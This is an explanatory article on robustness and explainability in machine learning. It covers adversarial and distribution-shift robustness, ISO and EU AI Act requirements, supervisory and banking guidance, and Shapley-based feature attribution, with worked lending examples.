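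A model that is more accurate on ordinary photographs usually does better on new ones too, so the researchers measured what they call effective robustness:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the original test set and acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted one. The function β gives the shifted accuracy expected from an ordinary model with the same original accuracy. If ordinary models that score 80% on the original set score 70% on the shifted one, a model that scores 80% on the original and 73% on the shifted set has an effective robustness of three percentage points.

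They then compared effective robustness on a natural shift, using new photographs gathered by repeating the original collection process, with robustness to synthetic changes. The correlation was 0.24 for corruptions such as noise and blur, and −0.05 for adversarial changes, so a model's resistance to attacks barely predicted how it would handle the new photographs.

Adversarially trained models were an exception on two sets of neighbouring video frames, which differ only slightly. Their accuracy on these frames was on average 6.7 and 4.9 points higher than expected from their baseline accuracy. But adversarial training had lowered that baseline, and when models of the same architecture were compared, the adversarially trained ones were still less accurate on these frames than those trained without it. On pictures of paintings and sculptures, one adversarially trained model was more accurate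 than its ordinary counterpart. Only training on larger and more varied data helped with several natural shifts, and the gains were small.

Later work helps explain why the results vary. Suppose a model must tell water birds from land birds, and in 95% of the training photographs the background matches the bird. The model can use the bird, the background or both. Wang and colleagues studied how adversarial changes to the training data affect which features a model uses, using simulated data with one reliable and one misleading feature. When the misleading feature was easier to tell apart, the changes could make the model depend on it more and perform worse on data where the correlation no longer held. When the reliable feature was easier to tell apart, or the correlation was only moderate, changes whose size was limited for each input could make the model more robust to this shift. Simulations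 cannot show how often each situation arises, and a developer would need to know a good deal about the data to predict which one applies.

*Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) tested five programs that detect faked faces in videos. Adversarial training helped them little when the videos came from a different collection, and in some cases it seemed to add weaknesses.

*On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (Yang, Tab and colleagues, 2024) found limited transfer between language models' robustness to attacks and their robustness to unfamiliar data. The two were unrelated in one model, negatively correlated in a larger model of the same family, and positively correlated in a third model. These are too few models to establish how size affects the relationship.

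Language models can also react very differently to changes that leave the meaning of a question intact. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice tests and measured how far eight models' accuracy fell. An AI model and human experts checked samples of the altered questions and found that 99.8% of those checked kept all the information needed to answer. For four of the models, the table gives the fall in percentage points under the most harmful change of each type, averaged over the six tests.

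| Model | Typos, spacing and other word-level changes | Extra symbols or blank space around the question | Added context, such as a persona | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Of the eight models, GPT-5 lost the fewest points from extra symbols and the most from paraphrase. Llama 3.1 8B lost nothing from paraphrase but more than 20 points from extra symbols. Which model is most robust therefore depends on whether the test adds symbols or paraphrases the text.

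Romanou and colleagues ran each test only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. They also ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be less affected. Still, among the six models whose weights are public, a single type of change altered the ranking in 63% of cases.

High accuracy on clean text does not reliably indicate robustness. In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026), the model with the highest accuracy on one set of clean requests lost 11.7 points when the requests contained typos, while a later version from the same family lost 1.3. These figures come from a single set of random typos.

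### Whether robustness costs accuracy

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained image classifiers with ordinary ones on unaltered images. On average, the robust models were 7.7 to 29.5 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary models, depending on the image collection and the type of change they were trained to resist. Part of that gap arises because the best ordinary models have better architectures. Between models with the same or similar architectures, the average gap was 3.5 to 17.5 points. On ImageNet, a large photo collection for which Bunzel could match every architecture exactly, it was 8.5 points.

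The size of the gap depends on which changes the model is trained to resist. The gap was smallest, at 3.5 points, for models trained to resist changes to small colour images with a Euclidean size of up to 0.5. It was 7.6 points for models trained on the same images to resist changes of up to 8/255 (about 0.03) in every value. Each image has 3,072 values, so the largest change of the second kind has a Euclidean size of √3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74, more than three times the first limit.

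Bunzel took the ordinary models' accuracy from published sources, which used various training methods, and had to compare about half of the robust models with an ordinary model of a related architecture. The direction of the result is still hardly in doubt, because only two robust models were more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, each by 0.4 points.

Researchers disagree about whether the loss is unavoidable. In 2019 Tsipras and colleagues argued on theoretical grounds that it is. In a simplified version of their argument, a model can use one strong clue, which is right in 95% of cases and which small changes cannot affect, and 10,000 independent weak clues. Each weak clue averages +0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1, so alone it is barely better than chance. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its expected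 value is three standard deviations from zero and its sign is right in 99.9% of cases.

If an attacker can move every weak clue by 0.06, the average flips from +0.03 to −0.03, and a model that relies on it is almost always wrong. A model that has to withstand such changes must rely on the strong clue, which limits its accuracy to about 95%. The loss of nearly five points comes from the data, so better training would not remove it.

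This shows that the trade-off is unavoidable for some data and some sets of changes, but not that it is unavoidable for real images. If the classes are so far apart that no allowed change can move a case from one to the other, the argument does not imply a trade-off. Pang and colleagues argued in 2022 that accuracy and robustness could be reconciled by defining robustness properly. The usual worst-case loss can penalise a perfectly accurate model because it treats any change of answer within the allowed range as an error, even where the right answer changes.

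Robust models have also become more accurate on unaltered images. For the small colour images with the limit of 8/255, Bunzel found that their average accuracy rose from 84.6% for models published in 2020 to 91.4% for those published in 2024. Some of the loss in accuracy was therefore avoidable. It remains an open question whether the rest is, but a developer choosing a robust model from those he examined would nearly always have to give up some accuracy.

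### Attempts to unify the concept

The philosophers Freiesleben and Grote (2023) argue that the different properties called robustness share more than a name. They define robustness as "the relative stability of a robustness target" when someone intervenes on a modifier. The target is whatever should stay stable, and the modifier is whatever changes. A full definition also needs a domain, the range of changes to consider, and a tolerance, the largest acceptable effect on the target. *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* (Hornischer, 2026) starts from this account.

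For the lender, the target could be the share of wrong decisions, the modifier the unemployment rate, the domain any rate up to 10%, and the tolerance two percentage points. The model is robust in this sense if no unemployment rate up to 10% raises the share of wrong decisions by more than two percentage points. Adversarial robustness fits the same pattern, with altered inputs as the modifier, and so does the stability of explanations, with the explanation as the target.

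This account may unite only the form of the definitions. The evidence on transfer suggests that two models can each satisfy a complete definition and have no useful property in common. The account is still useful as a checklist for identifying which parts of a definition are missing from a bare claim of robustness. It leaves open who should choose the domain and the tolerance.

A robustness requirement can be fully specified and still not be sensible. Hornischer proves that some natural demands on robustness can all hold only in trivial cases. Suppose a rule requires that any applicant the lender approves would also be approved if her income were up to €100 lower, with everything else the same. If the lender approves someone who earns €50,000, it must also approve her at €49,900 and, because that is also an approval, at €49,800. After 500 steps, it must approve her with no income. A model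 can comply only if lowering an applicant's income never turns an approval into a refusal.

Researchers usually avoid this problem by reporting the share of cases that are robust instead of requiring every case to be. Hornischer considers two weaker definitions. One requires some margin around every case, however small, but typical neural networks meet it regardless of their training, so it excludes almost nothing. The other is probabilistic and counts a decision as robust if it stays the same for, say, more than 70% of similar inputs, with closer inputs counting for more. Hornischer finds this definition promising but unsettled. It may suit random typing errors, but an attacker needs to find only one input that changes the decision, and up to 30% of similar inputs could still do so.

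## Robustness in standards, legislation and banking

Researchers usually define robustness for one kind of change at a time. Standards committees and legislators write for systems they have never seen, so they start with broader wording. Someone else, often the provider, then has to decide which changes the system must withstand and how much loss of performance is acceptable.

### From "any circumstances" to a list

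In international standards, an AI system is robust if it performs as well as usual "under any circumstances". Taken literally, this definition excludes every useful system, because no software can transcribe a recording that contains only static, and no credit model stays accurate when its data feed supplies random numbers.

In ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3, a draft standard on statistical tests of robustness for neural networks, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) treats the definition as a general goal that covers several narrower properties. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) find the same broad definition in the first part of the 24029 series, which European standards bodies have already adopted.

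Under the draft, developers begin by describing the domain of use, meaning the inputs the system is meant to handle. For a speech recogniser, this might be German as spoken in Germany. In-domain robustness concerns unusual conditions within that domain, such as background noise or technical terms borrowed from English. Out-of-domain robustness concerns conditions outside it, such as Austrian German. Users can learn from a test on Austrian speakers what to expect in Austria, even if the developers didn't build the product for use there.

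The developers also name the changes (perturbations) that the system should withstand, describe how strong these may be, and justify the choice. Before testing, they set and justify a threshold for each property. They test each perturbation separately where possible, and then in meaningful combinations. Once the system is in use, they regularly collect new data and check it against the same thresholds.

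Suppose the invented lender uses a neural network that correctly classifies 90% of past applicants, and allows accuracy to drop by up to three percentage points. Accuracy is 89% with typing errors, 88.5% with missing job details and 88% when unemployment rises by two points, so the model passes all three tests. When all three problems occur together, accuracy falls to 84% and the model fails. The rule on combinations would reveal this failure, provided the lender considers the combination meaningful.

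The draft requires far less than robustness under "any circumstances". A system that passes is robust "along that property", so the result covers only the conditions that the developers listed. The draft sets no minimum list of conditions and no minimum threshold, and developers can choose to assess only in-domain robustness. They must explain their choices in writing, so an assessor can challenge them, but a customer who is told only that the product is "robust" cannot. For example, if the lender tested only typing errors, the assessor can ask why it ignored unemployment.

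Under the draft, organisational measures can also make a system robust. For example, a system might detect unfamiliar conditions and hand control to a person. The test then measures how well it detects those conditions. If the lender's system recognises 95% of applications with faulty income data and sends them to loan officers, it could count as robust even if the model's estimates for those applications are useless.

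### What a small drop can hide

One of the draft's main methods is to measure how far performance drops, which can favour the worse of two systems. If the limit is again three points, a model whose accuracy falls from 95% to 90% fails and one whose accuracy falls from 85% to 83% passes, even though the first is more accurate in both conditions.

Nolte and colleagues warn that a model may also look more robust under some accuracy metrics than others, and suggest research into possible "robustness hacking", the selection of a favourable metric. Suppose 50 of 1,000 loan applicants would default. In normal conditions, the lender's model identifies 40 of them and wrongly refuses 50 of the 950 who would repay. After the economy changes, it identifies only 25 defaulters but wrongly refuses 40 good applicants. The share of all applicants it classifies correctly falls only from 94% to 93.5%, while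 the share of defaulters it identifies falls from 80% to 50%.

Accuracy has dropped by half a point, well within the limit. But recall, the share of defaulters the model identifies, has fallen from 80% to 50%, so 15 more people receive loans they cannot repay. ISO's draft requires metrics that suit the task, which should rule out relying on accuracy alone here, but the lender chooses the metrics first.

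The draft also lists cross-validation as a source of evidence. Similar scores on each part of the data suggest that the model is robust to changes in the data. ISO cautions that the method gives only a rough estimate. If the lender splits its past loans at random, every part comes from the same years, so the scores can agree closely even if the model would perform poorly in a recession.

The draft text may still change. Voting on it closed on 28 April 2026, according to *ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3*, a catalogue entry from Serbia's standards institute (ISS). In June, ISO still listed the standard as under development, and no final version seems to have appeared since. The standard will apply only to neural networks, so it would not cover a lender's decision tree.

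### Article 15 of the AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform "consistently" in those respects throughout their lifecycle. The Act doesn't define robustness. Paragraph 4 comes closest, by requiring systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its environment. Paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, covers attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter a system's use, outputs or performance, including through inputs designed to cause mistakes.

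Nolte and colleagues point out that this divides what researchers treat as one field, according to whether someone caused the problem on purpose. Suppose an applicant's income appears as €33,000 instead of €31,000, and the lender wrongly approves her. Paragraph 4 applies if a clerk mistyped the figure, and paragraph 5 if an intruder changed it. The model receives the same input either way, and the lender may never find out which happened. An applicant who overstates her own income is harder to classify. She acts on purpose but is entitled to fill in the form, so an authority could treat her as an attacker or as a foreseeable source of errors.

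The EU's 2019 ethics guidelines included resistance to attack under "technical robustness and safety". The Commission first moved it to cybersecurity in its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, but Recital 27 of the Act still uses "robustness" in the older sense. The EU's separate Cybersecurity Act includes accidents in its definition of a cyber threat. A certificate under that law can still count as evidence that a system meets the AI Act's narrower cybersecurity requirement.

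There is still a good argument for the division. In the image tests by Taori and colleagues, models' resistance to attacks barely predicted how well they handled new photographs. Separate duties make it harder for a provider to offer compliance with one as proof of compliance with the other. The committees are also writing separate standards. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), the cybersecurity draft, went to members for comment in May, about three months before the robustness project formally began.

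The wording may also set a stricter standard for robustness than for cybersecurity. Robustness must be as high "as possible", whereas cybersecurity measures need only suit the circumstances and risks. Nolte and colleagues suggest that providers have more control over errors than over attackers, which would justify the stricter duty. This argument is reasonable for a faulty data feed but less so for a recession, which no provider controls.

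For the most capable general-purpose models, the Act requires cybersecurity but does not explicitly require robustness. Nolte and colleagues found no explanation in the Act for this omission, and suggest that it may result from the late and complex negotiations over these models.

### Testing the model or the whole system

Article 15 applies to systems, while most researchers test models. Nolte and colleagues argue that providers should assess each component and then combine the results. They recognise that components can depend on one another, as the lender's model depends on its income feed. When the feed supplied monthly instead of annual income, each component could pass its own tests, so the lender would have to test the two together to find the fault.

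A system can also be more robust than its parts, and Article 15 mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. Suppose the main income feed fails on 1% of days and a backup feed on 2%. If the failures are independent, both fail on

0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002,

or 0.02% of days, which is about one day in 14 years. If both feeds buy their data from the same supplier, a single outage can stop them both and the backup adds little. No test of the model alone would reveal the benefit of the backup or this weakness.

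### Words the Act leaves open

Nolte and colleagues interpret "appropriate" in light of paragraph 4 to mean the highest possible level of robustness. But they add that providers must consider the intended purpose and the state of the art, and balance robustness against other requirements. Article 9 also allows some remaining risk. Given these limits, the strict reading may differ little in practice from the ordinary meaning of "appropriate".

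"Consistently" could mean that performance varies little over time, which researchers often measure by its variance. This would be a poor test on its own, because a system that is right in 70% of cases every month would score better than one that alternates between 88% and 94%. Consistency protects people only if the system must also meet a minimum level of performance.

The meaning of "lifecycle" is unclear because the Act uses "lifetime" elsewhere and defines neither term. "Lifecycle" might cover only the period of use, or everything from design to withdrawal. If it includes design, the lender should think about robustness when it chooses its 40 facts about each borrower, but otherwise it could wait until the system was ready for use.

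It makes sense to leave such words open, because models can fail in different ways. Tamponi and colleagues compare studies of two image classifiers that detect disease. One team tested a classifier for kidney cancer in tissue samples against six types of attack, each at three strengths. The other team trained a classifier for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays on images from a Chinese hospital and tested it on American ones as well. Both teams measured AUC before and after the change in images. If the Act had prescribed only one of these tests, it would have missed the risk covered by the other.

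A fixed test or number could also go out of date, and legislators would have to amend the Act to replace it. Open wording lets authorities expect more as methods improve.

This defence depends on someone else supplying the detail. The Commission has asked the standards bodies for concrete, verifiable specifications, with at least a range of technical options for providers to choose from. Its Joint Research Centre wants a small number of requirements that apply across sectors but are also "sufficiently prescriptive and clear". Tamponi and colleagues doubt that a single robustness standard can be both that broad and that prescriptive. They warn that very general standards would leave so much to interpretation that they could cause "superficial compliance". Nolte and colleagues support more detailed standards, but note that these can lag behind the technology as well. Until the Commission cites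 a robustness standard, providers have to choose their own tests and defend them.

### The Spanish supervisor's test

In the meantime, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published a non-binding guide to robustness to help providers. *Companies developing compliance with requirements* (2025), dated 10 December 2025, grew out of a pilot scheme for companies. One of its examples is a system that judges whether reports are false. The main danger is that particular words trigger the wrong classification. The most serious error is to treat a genuine report as false, because then nobody deals with it properly.

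The test works as follows:

1. The provider selects equal numbers of reports labelled true and false.
2. It takes a broad, general list of Spanish words.
3. For each report, it generates variants by randomly changing 5% of the words.
4. It measures how the system's response to the variants differs from its response to the originals.

The example doesn't specify a pass mark. Suppose the provider allows the classification to change in at most 5% of variants. Suppose also that the classifier has the fault the test is meant to find, and classifies a report as false whenever it contains one particular word. Half of the selected reports contain that word, once each.

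In a report of 200 words, each variant changes 10. If the report contains the trigger word, the chance that a variant removes it is 10/200, or 5%. If the report doesn't contain the word and the replacements come at random from a list of 10,000 words, the chance that a variant introduces it is about 10/10,000, or 0.1%. Across both kinds of report, the classification changes in about

(5% + 0.1%) / 2 ≈ 2.6%

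of variants, so the classifier passes.

Passing the test would therefore show that random word changes seldom alter the classification of reports like those in the sample. It would not show whether the original classification was right, whether it would stay the same if someone described the same event in different words, or what happens when someone reporting a real crime happens to use the trigger word. Some changes of classification may be correct, since replacing "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

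AESIA explains that local tests like this one give guarantees only for the samples tested. It also wants providers of high-risk systems to examine robustness across the whole range of expected inputs. As a further check, the provider compares the tested system's classifications with those of a separate formula based on word frequencies.

The guide also covers problems that word changes cannot reveal. In another example, an employer uses AI to help decide promotions, but some employees' records are incomplete. The system lists employees whose records contain less information than average so that staff can fill in the gaps. An employee could also lose her place in the ranking if the system calculates her score too slowly, so AESIA counts processing speed as part of robustness, though a machine learning researcher would probably call it efficiency.

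A clause on feedback loops in paragraph 4 requires providers of systems that "continue to learn" in use to reduce the risk that biased outputs affect later inputs. The lender has such a loop, since it learns whether people repay only if it approves them. If the model wrongly refuses a certain type of applicant, new loan records will contain few people of that type, and retraining may not correct the mistake. Nolte and colleagues take the clause to cover only models that update continuously. This would exclude a lender that retrains its model once a year, though they think Article 15's general duty may cover other loops. AESIA includes systems that developers update at planned intervals, so on its reading the clause would apply to that lender.

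The guide's number for the main standard on accuracy and robustness is already out of date. AESIA tells providers to expect it as prEN 18229-2. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, shows that by July 2026 that number belonged to a standard on transparency and that robustness was covered in Part 5.

### NIST's "variety of circumstances"

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It defines robustness as maintaining performance under "a variety of circumstances", a phrase NIST took from another ISO/IEC document. "A variety" is easier to satisfy than "any", but NIST adds that a system should limit harm to people in settings its developers did not expect.

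Suppose unemployment rises far above anything in the lender's data, and the system responds by sending every application to a loan officer. The model has not maintained its performance, so on its own it fails the ISO/IEC definition of robustness. The system as a whole may still do what NIST wants, because it doesn't automatically refuse anyone based on an unreliable estimate. NIST's framework sets no thresholds and does not bind the lender, so in practice it gives reviewers questions to ask.

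### Robustness in banks

US bank guidance used to mention robustness. In the covering letter for SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve called for developers to test that a model was "accurate, robust, and stable". The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, in its own version of the guidance, recommended two practices similar to researchers' tests.

In sensitivity analysis, staff make small changes to inputs or parameters and check that the output stays within an expected range. If they raise an applicant's income by 1% in a credit model, her estimated probability of default should fall slightly. If it jumps from 0.03 to 0.09, something is wrong. Staff can also change several inputs together, which may expose interactions that they would miss by changing one at a time.

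In model stress testing, banks try a much wider range of values, including extreme ones, "to verify that the model is robust". A lender might enter an income of zero or an unemployment rate of 20%. This is partly to find where the model stops working. Managers can then restrict its use, rely on it less or replace it. A model that fails at 20% unemployment may stay in use while unemployment is 5%, and staff can watch for conditions that approach the limit.

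SR 26-2, the guidance from the Federal Reserve and other agencies that replaced SR 11-7, mentions out-of-time testing, back-testing, comparisons of alternative assumptions, and monitoring for changes in clients, products and markets. It does not use the words "robust", "sensitivity" or "stress". In an out-of-time test, a lender could train its model on loans from 2018 to 2021 and test it on loans from 2022. If accuracy falls from 90% to 86%, the model predicts less accurately for newer borrowers.

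Such a test covers only changes that have already happened. Monitoring can detect any change that affects the results, but only after the model has made decisions about real people. The lender's model predicts default within two years, so the full results for this month's loans will take two years to arrive. Many banks will probably keep using sensitivity analysis, which can give a warning before launch, but dropping it would not contradict anything specific in SR 26-2.

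"Stress test" has another meaning in banking. The Federal Reserve tests whether large banks would have enough capital to survive a severe recession, using its own models to project their losses. Its *Stress Testing Policy Statement* calls for these models to be "robust and stable", meaning that projections should change because of changes in risks, scenarios or the models' design, rather than temporary factors.

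The policy even slows some improvements. If a redesigned model would change any bank's main capital ratio by at least half a percentage point, the Federal Reserve averages the old and new results in the first year. A bank with a projected ratio of 10.0% under the old model and 9.2% under the new one would get 9.6%. If the new model is more accurate, averaging makes the result more stable but less accurate.

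A model that is stable in this sense can still change its output when conditions change. Suppose a recession would raise a bank's default rate from 3% to 6%. A model that projects 3% in both conditions would underestimate defaults in the recession by half. ISO's draft includes stability, meaning an unchanged output, as one possible robustness property. That property suits a speech recogniser that faces background noise, but not a bank's loss model in a recession.

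### A fall in accuracy with no altered input

A system's accuracy can fall even though nobody's data contain an error and the model treats each kind of person exactly as before. Suppose the lender's model is right about 95% of applicants in group A and 70% in group B. At first, 90% of applicants belong to group A, so overall accuracy is

0.90 × 95% + 0.10 × 70% = 92.5%.

The lender then advertises in a new region, and the groups become equal in size. Overall accuracy is now

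0.50 × 95% + 0.50 × 70% = 82.5%.

Among 10,000 applicants, the number of wrong decisions rises from 750 to 1,750. Whether this is a robustness failure depends on the definition or practice applied.

| Definition or practice | Does the 10-point fall count as a robustness failure? |
|---|---|
| Worst-case loss on altered inputs | No, because no applicant's data changed |
| Loss under distribution shift | Yes, if the acceptable loss is less than 10 points |
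| Draft ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Yes, if the developer tests this change of mix with a threshold of 10 points or less |
| AI Act, Article 15(4) | Unclear, because a new mix of applicants may not be an error, fault or inconsistency |
| AI Act, Article 15(5) | No, because nobody attacked the system |
| AESIA's 5% word test, adapted to loan data | No, because it changes individual records and not the mix |
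| NIST's framework | Yes, if the new mix is among the circumstances considered and the loss is unacceptable |
| Sensitivity analysis in a bank | No, because the output for each applicant is as expected |
| Monitoring under SR 26-2 | The bank should notice it, but SR 26-2 would call it a change in performance |

ISO gives a very similar example, in which developers design a speech recogniser for equal numbers of men and women, and an organisation then uses it where 80% of speakers are men. ISO calls any resulting change in performance "a robustness concern". Under the AI Act, the lender's case probably fits the requirement to perform consistently in Article 15(1) better than Article 15(4), although Nolte and colleagues would also include distribution shift under Article 15(4).

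Even the definitions that count the fall in accuracy may not help group B. Its members face a 30% chance of a wrong decision both before and after the mix changes. The drop in overall accuracy equals the accuracy gap between the groups multiplied by the change in group A's share, here 25 × 0.4 = 10 points. If the lender raised accuracy for group B to 90%, the same change of mix would lower overall accuracy by only 5 × 0.4 = 2 points. But the lender could also remove the drop entirely by reducing accuracy for group A to 70%, the same as for group B.

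## Explainability in machine learning research

Explainability is about why a model gives the output it does, but researchers use the word for several different things. Suppose the invented lender's average estimated probability of default is 0.05, but its estimate for one applicant is 0.11, so it refuses her. Someone who asks for an explanation could get any of the following.

| Kind of explanation | What it describes | Example |
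|---|---|---|
| Interpretable model | How the model reaches every decision | A scorecard with three questions and a pass mark |
| Attribution | How much each input contributed to one output | Missed payments account for 0.04 of the gap between 0.11 and 0.05 |
| Counterfactual | The smallest change that would alter the outcome | With €4,000 more income, her estimate would be 0.08 and the lender would approve her |
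| Account of internal mechanisms | The calculations inside the model | A group of units in a neural network responds to irregular income |
| Stated reasoning | Text that a language model writes about its answer | "Her debts are high for her income" |

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what the model computed. Faithfulness is rarely an issue for an interpretable model, because the model needs no separate explanation. A counterfactual is easy to check, because the lender can enter the higher income and see whether the estimate falls to 0.08. Attributions and stated reasoning are harder to check, and most of the dispute is about them.

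### The dispute over black boxes

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that many researchers called their models interpretable without explaining what they meant. He identified two competing ideas of interpretability. Transparency concerns how the model works, while post-hoc explanation gives people further information about it after training. *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2019) describes two of his forms of transparency: simulatability, which applies to the model as a whole, and decomposability, which requires an intuitive explanation for each input, parameter and calculation.

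A scorecard with three questions is simple enough to work through in one's head, and it is decomposable, meaning that each of its parts can be explained. A linear formula that multiplies 40 inputs by 40 weights may also be decomposable, but few people could work through it in their heads. If one of the inputs is itself the output of a complicated formula, the model may not even be decomposable. Lipton therefore questioned the common claim that linear models are interpretable and deep neural networks are not.

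Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that developers should build interpretable models from the start, because attempts to explain black boxes are likely to perpetuate bad practice and could cause serious harm. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) makes a similar case and expresses doubt that high-stakes decisions ever require a black box. It defines a black box as a model that is either too complicated to understand or proprietary. By that definition, even a three-question scorecard that anyone could follow is a black box if its vendor keeps it secret.

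One objection to Rudin's argument is that complex models are often more accurate than simple ones, as *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) notes. How much accuracy a lender would give up depends on its data, and it can find out only by trying to build a good simple model, which Rudin's argument would have it do anyway. The paper also cites an experiment in which people using supposedly interpretable models could be worse at noticing and correcting the models' mistakes. Some tasks, such as drafting letters, cannot be done by a simple model like a scorecard. Rudin's argument is therefore much stronger for a model that predicts loan default from 40 inputs than for a language model.

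### Two correct attributions for one decision

Many attribution methods use the Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory. It divides the players' joint winnings according to what each one adds. In machine learning, the players are the inputs and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for one case and its average output. SHAP is the best-known of these methods.

Let v(S) be the output to expect when only the inputs in the set S are known. The inputs become known one at a time, and each gets credit for the change it causes. Because the credit depends on the order, the formula averages over every possible order. For *n* inputs, the attribution to input *i* is

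φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all n! orders and S contains the inputs that come before *i* in each order.

Suppose a model has two inputs, each 1 or 0 with equal chance. The model outputs the value of input 1 and ignores input 2, but in the data the two inputs are always equal. For an applicant whose inputs are both 1, the output is 1, which is 0.5 above the average output. The attributions must divide this 0.5 between the two inputs.

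To do this, someone has to decide what output to expect when only input 2 is known. If the calculation treats the inputs as independent, input 2 gives no information and the expected output stays at 0.5. If it accounts for the correlation, knowing that input 2 is 1 means that input 1 is also 1, so the expected output is 1.

| Known inputs | Expected output, inputs varied independently | Expected output, correlation respected |
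|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Input 1 only | 1 | 1 |
| Input 2 only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the independent version, input 1 adds 0.5 in either order and input 2 adds nothing, so the attributions are 0.5 and 0. In the correlated version, whichever input comes first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so averaging over the two orders gives each input an attribution of 0.25.

Both results are calculated correctly. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) introduced this example in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* to argue for the independent version. They say an explanation should show how the output would change if someone changed the inputs to the software, whatever caused those inputs in the outside world. An input that the model ignores should then be assigned zero. The drawback is that the calculation may run the model on impossible cases, here an applicant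 with 0 and 1, for whom a trained model's output could be arbitrary.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) replied in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither version is right in general. Suppose input 1 records whether the applicant lives in a certain district and input 2 whether she belongs to a certain ethnic group. Someone who wants to know which entry on the form would change the decision needs 0.5 and 0. An auditor looking for indirect discrimination may prefer 0.25 and 0.25, because the zero hides that the model treats the two groups differently.

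Chen and colleagues tested both versions on real loan data. For each applicant, they ranked the inputs by attribution and set them to their average values one by one. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the ranking from the independent version. That was almost bound to happen, because for a linear model the independent attribution is

weight × (applicant's value − average value),

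which is exactly how much the model's score changes when that input moves to its average. In their other test, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The correlated version found more of the 40, because it gave credit to related genes that the model had left out.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third definition, which accounts for causal relationships. In the lending example, if belonging to the ethnic group leads people to live in the district, the causal attributions are 0.25 and 0.25. If something else causes both, the attributions are 0.5 and 0. Computing them therefore requires a causal theory of where people live, which the loan records alone may not supply.

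Attributions also depend on the choice of comparison. If the calculation compares the applicant with someone whose inputs are both 0, instead of with the average, input 1 gets an attribution of 1. Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that no attribution method is free of such assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. Without knowing these assumptions, a reader who sees "income: 0.25" cannot tell what the number measures.

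### How often attribution methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies to study how often attribution methods disagree in practice. All 25 used these methods in their work, 22 almost always used more than one on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One interviewee had seen a past bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal under one method and against it under another.

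The researchers then applied six methods to models trained on four data sets: criminal risk scores, German loan applications, news articles and photographs. One method was KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP. Another was LIME, which makes small changes to a case and fits a simple formula to the model's responses. The other four used gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each input changes.

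One measure, feature agreement, is the share of top inputs that two explanation methods have in common. Another, rank agreement, counts only the shared inputs that are in the same position in both lists. If one method lists income, debts and missed payments, and another lists debts, income and missed payments, feature agreement is 3/3 but rank agreement is only 1/3.

For news articles, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of explanation methods. But for photographs divided into large regions, LIME and KernelSHAP had a high rank agreement of 0.85. Two gradient methods applied to individual pixels had a rank correlation of 0.001, or essentially none. How much the methods disagree therefore depends heavily on the data and on what counts as an input.

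In a separate survey, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses about how they resolved such conflicts, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know what to do. The samples were small, but the result is worrying because a lender with no established rule for choosing between methods can pick the one whose answer it prefers. This matters most when the lender's interests conflict with the applicant's.

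Disagreement alone does not show that either method is unfaithful. In the two-input example, both attributions are correct, but they answer different questions. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreements to dependence between inputs and to interactions, where the effect of one input depends on the value of another. It looks for groups of cases where the explanations agree. A lender might find such groups useful, but agreement would not prove that the explanations answer the applicant's question.

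Explanations can also differ between models that make the same predictions. *GRANITE* and the paper by Krishna and colleagues compare explanations of a single model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares different types of model whose predictions agree, and finds that their attributions still differ by type. If the lender replaced a decision tree with a linear formula that approved exactly the same people, its explanations could still change.

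### What attributions cannot guarantee

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in a journal in 2024) proved a limit on a large class of methods, those that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between this output and the average. It is linear if, when inputs have separate effects, each attribution depends only on that input's own effect. Both properties hold for SHAP and for Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's rate of change along a straight line from a reference case to the actual one.

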